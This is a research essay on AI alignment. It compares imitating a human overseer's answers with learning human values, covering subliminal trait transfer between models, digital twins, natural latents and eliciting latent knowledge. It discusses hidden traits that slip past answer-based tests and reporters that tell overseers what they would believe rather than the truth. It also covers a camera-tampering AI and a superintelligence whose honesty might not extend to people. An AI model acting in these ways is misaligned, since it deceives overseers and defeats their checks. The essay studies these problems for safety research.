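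Shai and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues because probing and fine-tuning measure different things. A probe shows that a model contains some information, while fine-tuning shows whether the model uses that information when it learns a new task. An imitator of Hugh has a task somewhere between the two, since it must give the same kind of output about new questions. The orbit network predicted positions well in new solar systems but failed when it had to predict forces instead. This is some reason to trust an imitator with new cost figures, but much less reason to trust it the first time somebody asks about fairness.

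### Several agents exchanging messages

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies a hidden process that looks more like a consultation. Two small random machines with memories respond to each other's symbols. A transformer reads both sides of the exchange and learns to predict what comes next.

An ideal reader can keep a separate belief state for each agent, and the network learned to do the same. Probes recovered each belief state with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent, its predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to those of an ideal reader with the new belief. Some other processes didn't respond to this kind of editing.

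Separate beliefs also take fewer dimensions to represent. In a version of the game of telephone where each agent passes its output to the next, a joint belief state for five agents can take up to 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 5 × 8 = 40. For three or more agents, the size of the network's representation closely matched the prediction for separate beliefs.

The saving can disappear if the network sees only part of the exchange. In another experiment, an ideal reader needed 8 dimensions when it saw the whole exchange and about 22 when it saw only one agent's symbols. Hiding one side also raised the number of dimensions the trained networks used, from 16 to 27 on average, with an increase in all ten comparisons.

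The model that answers questions in the amplification loop trains only on questions and final answers, so almost all of the loop's messages are hidden from it. If Ehrlich and colleagues' result carries over, this would make it harder for the model to form a neat representation of each member of the consultation. Storing the subquestions and replies would make that easier, and overseers might then be able to inspect the model's representation of one copy at a time.

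It's uncertain whether the result carries over, because the networks were small and trained only on artificial agents with a handful of states each. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process that produces two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. Finding agents inside a network therefore doesn't prove that they match the agents that produced the data. Several descriptions may fit, and the researchers don't know which one a network would learn.

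### Predicting people in general and one person in particular

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) presents a model of human choices in psychology experiments and describes it as a foundation model of human cognition. Critics dispute whether a model that predicts choices is a model of cognition.

The two-step task is a standard experiment for distinguishing two strategies that psychologists call model-free and model-based. Suppose you choose between two spaceships. Ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the blue one, but each sometimes goes to the other planet. You take ship A, it goes to the blue planet, and you win a prize there. If you use the model-free strategy, you repeat the choice that was rewarded and take ship A again. If you use the model-based strategy, you consider where the ships usually go and take ship B, because it is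 more likely to return you to the blue planet.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's simulated players reproduce the human mixture of strategies, with some players mostly model-free and others mostly model-based. Centaur's average error in predicting real people's choices was 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to giving a probability of about 60 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

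The same paper objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice by looking ahead. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition" and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from humans.

The lack of a built-in mechanism is weak evidence, because a network can learn one in training. Shai and colleagues found belief states in transformers that nobody had designed to have them. The other objection is harder to answer with accurate predictions, since both sides expect them. But an imitator of Hugh doesn't have to think as he does if its answers change whenever his would. It matters more whether the imitator has learned about Hugh or only about people in general.

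*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies of "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin had access to its person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people, so they accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no information about the person.

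An earlier study had looked much more promising. It built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. That figure is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a twin that matches 68 percent scores 68/80 = 85 percent. Many survey questions have an answer that most people give, so a generic model could achieve some of this accuracy, and the figure doesn't show how much.

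*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness in personality tests. Many models made small errors on average while staying close to the typical score for the whole population. Suppose half of all people score 2.5 on a trait and the other half score 3.5. A model that gives everyone a 3 is off by only half a point each time, but it doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The study found clear signs of individual prediction for only a few traits and models, most convincingly with GPT-4, which is now an old model.

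If Hugh usually answers tram questions as any sensible engineer would, a model that imitates him could likewise have a low error rate but make most of its errors where his judgment is unusual, for example if he gives more weight to poor districts than his colleagues do. Hugh could supply far more than 500 answers, and designers could choose questions on which he disagrees with other engineers. The twin studies don't show how much this would help.

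### Owls in lists of numbers

So far, the danger has been that a model learns too little from its training data. It can also learn something that nobody can find in them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
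2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. Train a student model on the teacher's answers.
4. Ask the student questions related to the trait.

The student sometimes inherits the trait, even though its training data never mention cats. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect is reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in two smaller open models.

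*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation. The teacher's trait acts like a fixed push on its activations in one direction, which also slightly changes which numbers it writes. If the student starts as a copy of the same model, learning the same push may be the easiest way to match those numbers. The push would then steer the student towards cats, whatever the question. This fits the finding that the effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

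Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the experiment to ten generations. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls and asked it to continue 30,000 number sequences with eight more numbers each. They filtered out every answer containing anything except digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, and that copy wrote the numbers for the next generation.

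When asked to choose an animal, the first teacher mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the next generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, the trait therefore lost only about 10 percent of its remaining strength per generation:

(21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90.

A model could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the instructions that normally precede a question, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but a probe still found a shift in the owl direction on all 20 test questions. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without those instructions. A test based only on answers could therefore miss a trait that would appear under other conditions.

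The decay rates describe only three chains, two of which the researchers chose because many of their teachers' answers passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so the filter left very little to train on, and the trait disappeared.

The main criticism is that subliminal learning may depend on how researchers train the student. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Vo and colleagues report that in one 2026 study, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network instead. OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes models for customers, so nobody outside the company can check whether the GPT results depend on LoRA.

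### A teacher that includes earlier models

In amplification, the teacher is Hugh working with the current model, and the next model may start from the same original network as the current model. These conditions favour subliminal learning, except that a human writes the answers.

How much protection this gives depends on how much Hugh writes. Hubinger notes that designers don't always have to use a real human for the amplification step, and the 2018 implementation used a second model trained to stand in for one. All the training data are then model output, as in the owl experiments. When Hugh does write the answers, a trait has to survive his rewriting, which is probably more likely if he copies long passages from the model's replies than if he reads two cost estimates and writes "A".

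The kind of question also matters, because a teacher's trait can affect the choices the question leaves open. A teacher making up eight numbers can choose any digits, and one writing an essay on what the town owes its poorer districts also has a great deal of freedom. If the documents say that design B costs 15 million a year to maintain, a teacher answering correctly has no such choice. Vo and colleagues also mention a 2026 result by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models with different designs. Starting each new model from a different network may therefore offer less protection than the number experiments suggest.

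A model that inherited an earlier model's preference for owls would depart from HCH, which contains only humans and so has nothing corresponding to that preference. Better records couldn't fix this. Even if every stored answer were exactly what Hugh meant to write, and a check found no errors, the next model could still learn the trait along with his judgment.

Hubinger's plan to have the amplified human inspect each new model could help, because Vo and colleagues' probe detected the trait even when the answers didn't show it. But they built the probe from teacher models they had trained to love owls, so they knew which trait to look for. An overseer wouldn't know that, and the model assisting the overseer might have the same trait.

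None of these experiments puts a person between teacher and student or includes amplification, in which many copies of the current model contribute to each answer. Amplification might weaken a trait by giving Hugh more replies to compare, or strengthen it because all the copies share it.

### Tasks that have a right answer

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole amplification loop in 2018, though on toy problems and with a short program in place of the human. They measured how often the models got new problems right.

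Such a test can't distinguish a model of the consultation from a model of the task. Every correct method of applying a shuffle gives the same result, so a network that had learned the program's way of splitting up the problem would score the same as one that had found its own method. With a tram question, the only correct answer may be the one the consultation would reach, and a model using its own method could reach a different one.

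Researchers could test whether a model learns to predict people's choices or the record of those choices by adding a known fault to the recording. Participants would answer tram questions with a model's help, using a form that changes their choice to "A" after every long session. Researchers would then train a new model on the stored answers and give it new questions that take people a long time, comparing its answers with what the participants say they would choose. The results on belief states suggest that a capable model would learn to predict the form's stored answers if the fault is this regular.

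## Whether human answers are easier to point at than human values

If a model did learn to predict the faulty form, designers who had defined the target as HCH's answer would still need some way to point the model at that answer. Changing the target could still be worthwhile if "what Hugh would answer" is easier to point at than "what Hugh values".

Four questions help compare the two targets. Can people obtain samples of the target? Can they tell when the AI has missed it? How large a miss can they tolerate? Does the AI's model of the world already contain the target, so that training only has to pick it out?

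### What asking Hugh provides

Christiano wrote that HCH is "easy to specify very precisely", and the equation that defines it fits on one short line. It can be this short because H stands for a real person. The designers can give that person a question, so they don't have to describe him.

An answer Hugh writes is a sample of the target, at least if the record is sound, but nobody can sample his values this way. His choices are only evidence about his values, and many different values could have led to the same choice.

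If Hugh answers 300 questions drawn at random from a larger set and the model matches him every time, the model probably gets his answer wrong on fewer than 1 percent of the questions in that set.

Now suppose the target is how well each tram design serves riders, and Hugh is wrong about this 5 percent of the time. A model that is always right will disagree with him on about 15 of the 300 questions, while a model that copies his opinions will match him on all of them. Designers who relied on this check would discard the better model.

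Answers are therefore easy to sample and errors are easy to detect, but only for consultations that can take place. Designers can sample the answers Hugh gives with the current model's help, but not the answers HCH would give. Even Hugh won't notice an error if the model's replies have persuaded him of it.

### One bad plan in a thousand

Errors also seem to do less harm when the target is human answers rather than human values. Suppose a model of Hugh's values scores 1,000 tram plans and is wrong only about a dangerous one, which it scores highest. A system that builds the highest-scoring plan will build the dangerous one. An imitator that gets one question in 1,000 wrong still answers the other 999 correctly.

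This is why Goodhart's law is a bigger threat to a system that maximizes an estimate of human values than to one that predicts what a person would say.

But Hugh can also use a consultation to search for the plan with the highest score. If he asks 1,000 copies to rate one plan each and picks the plan with the best rating, a single rating that is mistakenly high can decide the outcome. Imitation keeps its advantage only while nobody uses the imitators to search through large numbers of options, which is an obvious way to make a consultation more capable. Whether amplification meets Christiano's condition, that it must add capability without harmful optimization, therefore depends partly on how Hugh uses his copies.

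### Concepts that a learner finds unaided

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considered how an AI's model of the world might come to include a concept of human values without anyone building it in. A system trained only to predict the world may form this concept because it helps predict what people do. Designers would then need only enough labelled examples to show which concept they mean.

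People seem to learn words in this way. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to define a concept from nothing, so the baby must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before hearing the word.

Wentworth also warned that a model trained on a proxy may learn the proxy instead of the intended target. The labels come from people's judgments, which only approximate their values, and a good predictor of people will have concepts of both. As with the faulty form, more labels of the same kind only make the model more likely to learn the judgments.

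If the target is a person's answers, his judgments are no longer a proxy, so this warning is weaker. It still applies to anything that changes his answers before they are recorded.

It is less clear that the AI's model already contains the target. A language model has learned a lot about what people in general would write, but the studies of digital twins suggest that it has learned much less about how one person differs from the rest. Its training text contains many discussions of fairness and kindness, but probably very little about Hugh. It contains no HCH transcripts. In this respect, human values may be easier to point at than human answers.

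Even if a network contains a concept, designers may not be able to isolate it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests methods that break a network's activations into separate features. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. A researcher who found a feature that responds to fairness could not assume that it was the only one, or that changing it would affect only fairness.

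### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell prove conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They consider two idealized agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, X_1 and X_2. The agents may explain these observations with different latent variables, but each agent's variable must account for everything that X_1 and X_2 have in common. Alice wants to be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

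She can be sure of this if Λ satisfies two conditions, and only then:

- **Mediation.** If you know Λ, learning X_1 gives you no further information about X_2: P(X_1, X_2 | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) × P(X_2 | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to work out Λ: Λ = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. You can work it out from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by studying those in a distant one.

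The proof relies on Bob's variable capturing everything that X_1 and X_2 have in common. Either observation reveals Λ, so Λ is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. This redundancy is necessary because Bob could choose X_1 or X_2 as his variable, so Λ must be a function of each.

The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

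This helps explain why answers are easier to translate than values. Hugh's written answers are observations, which the agents agree about by assumption. But his answer to a new question would depend on latent variables, such as how much weight he gives to poor districts.

Suppose designers split 1,000 of his stored answers into two halves. If each half contains many questions about poor districts, either half reveals the weight he gives them, and once that weight is known, his answers in one half may give little information about those in the other. The weight is then roughly a natural latent, and any model that fully explains what the halves have in common must contain it in some form. If only one of the thousand questions involves a poor district, one half gives no information about the weight, and this guarantee fails.

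Designers can therefore improve their chances by asking the important kinds of question many times and in many settings. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) likewise argue in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that machines need to compare diverse observations to recover the true concepts behind their data. But a regular fault passes the same test. If both halves include enough long sessions, either one is enough to show that the form resets to "A", so the theorem applies to the rule about the form just as it applies to Hugh's concern for the poor.

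The theorem is less useful for human values. Natural latents don't always exist, and where they do, the agents still have to work out which words refer to them. Wentworth and Lorell's worked examples are gases, dice, coins and a type of random process.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, points out that work on natural latents repeatedly uses examples like gases, dogs and trees and rarely deals with "friendship" or "goodness". It proposes test cases ranging from simple objects, including a particular ball named Bluey, to monogamy and consciousness.

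Commenters quickly found difficult cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because chairs seem to have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another raised "honesty". A person who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, yet few people would call the trap dishonest, perhaps because nobody thinks of ants as conversation partners. The commenter worried that a superintelligent AI might see people the same way, and that its concept of honesty might then not cover how it treats them.

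The post's author still hopes that some concepts are so useful that almost all agents will form them, but describes this as an empirical claim that people will "eventually figure out how to test". It is an open question whether anything as abstract as fairness meets the two conditions.

### What the overseer has to find out

Answers do better than values on most of these questions, but imitation was never meant to be enough on its own. In the exchange that MIRI published in 2018, Christiano relied on informed oversight to catch harmful side effects that an imperfect imitator might produce.

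He suggested that designers could give the overseer some insight into the model's reasoning by training a second model that shares weights with the first and explains what the first is doing.

Suppose a new model produces a timetable for the trams. Hugh, working with many copies of the previous model, has to decide whether using the timetable would have any effect besides running the trams. Predicting what Hugh would say after reading it won't help much, because he can't see a hidden side effect in a list of departure times. He needs to find out what information the new model has about its proposal.

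The overseer may not need to understand the whole model, as long as it can rule out harmful purposes. But Hugh understands "harmful" in terms of people, streets and brakes, while the model may represent its purpose in terms he has never used. Informed oversight therefore brings back the need to translate between Hugh's concepts and the AI's, which HCH had removed.

### A diamond on camera

Christiano later studied this difficulty at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC described the core of it as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

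In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video would look just as good.

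To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense take the tampering into account. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is how to train an extra part of the AI, the reporter, to say what the AI knows. People can train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, but at least two different reporters would get all of those right:

- The **direct translator** looks up what the AI's model contains about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
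- The **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

When the video would fool a person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

The goal of amplification is to train a model very like a human simulator. A model that says what Hugh would say succeeds if the target is Hugh's answer, but if the target is what the AI knows, it fails in the cases where people most need its help. Mistakes in people's labels would even favour the simulator, just as the form's errors favoured a model of the form.

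A preference for simple reporters doesn't reliably favor direct translators over human simulators. A human simulator has to contain the human's model of the world, which has a fixed size. A direct translator has to connect human concepts to the AI's model, and a larger model may need a longer translation. As a made-up example, suppose describing the human's model takes a million bits, and the translation takes one bit for every 1,000 variables in the AI's model. With 100 million variables, the translation needs only 100,000 bits, so the direct translator is simpler, but with 10 billion it needs 10 million bits, and the human simulator is simpler.

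Designers could instead penalize reporters that need a lot of computation, since a direct translator can reuse work that the AI has already done. Christiano and colleagues answer with a counterexample in which a robber first rigs the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may or may not steal it. A reporter penalized for computation could stop there and answer "safe".

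Better overseers may not be enough either. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification and similar methods overcome all their other difficulties, and conclude that ELK would remain. An amplified human learns through arguments and experiments, while the AI learned through gradient descent, which may acquire some knowledge much more easily than anyone could explain it. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does may be far harder than training one to predict the fold. An overseer could therefore be smarter than the model in most respects and still not understand a crucial fact.

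Informed oversight therefore adds a target that is often as hard to point at as human values:

| | What Hugh would answer | What Hugh values | What the AI knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people sample it? | Yes, by asking him | No, they see only choices and opinions | Only in cases they understand themselves |
| Can they detect errors? | Usually, unless the model has misled Hugh | Only by relying on further opinions | Not where the AI understands more than they do |
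| How much error can they afford? | Some, if nobody searches over the answers | Very little if a system optimizes hard | Little, since one hidden side effect may be enough |
| Does the AI's model contain it? | People in general, but perhaps not Hugh | Perhaps | Yes, but in an unknown form |

But the overseer doesn't have to translate everything Hugh cares about. Christiano and colleagues restrict ELK to plain factual questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room or whether people are alive. They think this may be enough for safety, because people who stay safe can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves. The overseer would only need to know what the timetable does, and Hugh would still decide what is fair to the poor district.

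Questions about plain facts can also use mistaken concepts. Suppose people believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real is causing the pattern that people use the word for. If someone instead poisoned the guests and caused the same symptoms, the AI should say that it wasn't miasma. They consider this a borderline case and think research should start with clearer cases.

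### ELK in 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem is hard. They wanted a method that works no matter how training shapes the AI's mind. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that such a method is possible and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

ARC now spends most of its effort on a more basic question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in a personal capacity, describes a plan to analyse a model's weights to estimate how often it would behave catastrophically. Unlike ordinary testing, this method would not need bad behaviour to turn up in a sample. ARC's best results so far concern much simpler quantities. For example, it can estimate the average output of simple networks more efficiently than by running them on random inputs,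 as long as accuracy is averaged over all the weights a network might have.

The plan also requires researchers to watch the model during training, because the finished model might be impossible to understand. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, nobody could understand the network by studying the finished version. The amplification loop may suit this plan, since it trains a new model in every round and an overseer could watch each one.

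The part of the agenda closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would detect whether an output looks good "for the right reasons". In the diamond example, it would distinguish videos that look good because the diamond is safe from those that look good because somebody rigged the camera. According to the ARC researcher, nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is "mostly on the back burner".

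The same account calls the choice of what to align an AI to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. It describes the difference between making the world good and making the user think the world is good as a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to handle. This is again the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, so the problem that Christiano's 2018 scheme depended on solving is still open.

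### Trusting a better judge

Demski proposes that people only need good reason to believe that an AI tracks what they care about, which would make an exact translation unnecessary. In his variations on *The Pointers Problem*, people who can't follow a psychiatrist's theory of depression can still see that it has led to better drugs and therapies.

Demski argues that people could form beliefs about an AI in a similar way, by watching what it does and examining its design. He also suggests that they might not need to believe the AI tracks any particular variable, and that expecting its policy to achieve good things could be enough.

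This is an advantage in the depression example, where no good translation may exist. But a track record includes only cases where people eventually learned the truth. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same record in every case people can judge for themselves. Someone who starts by thinking the two are equally likely will still think so after 1,000 correct reports.

People can get better evidence by setting up cases in which they know more than an ordinary observer. Christiano and colleagues consider an operator who secretly tampers with the camera and labels the example himself. Suppose there are 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer will get this case wrong, which gives people a reason to distrust it.

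A reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check all 100 flaws will answer correctly. It may still miss a flaw that depends on physics nobody knows. Staged cases give people grounds to trust the AI on anything a person could have worked out, but those grounds weaken as the AI moves beyond human knowledge. For conclusions no person could have worked out, people would have to examine how the AI reached them, which requires informed oversight.

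Demski's test therefore still requires comparing answers with values. People can have good reason to believe that an imitator tracks Hugh's answers, because they can ask him. They have less reason to believe that an AI tracks his values, especially where the AI understands the situation much better than he does.

Demski also suggests giving a system feedback on how it interprets its goal, and having it treat all feedback as a proxy. Such a system would treat an "A" stored after a long session as evidence about what Hugh chose, and could come to doubt that the form is reliable. But people would have to find out how the system interprets its goal before they could correct that interpretation.
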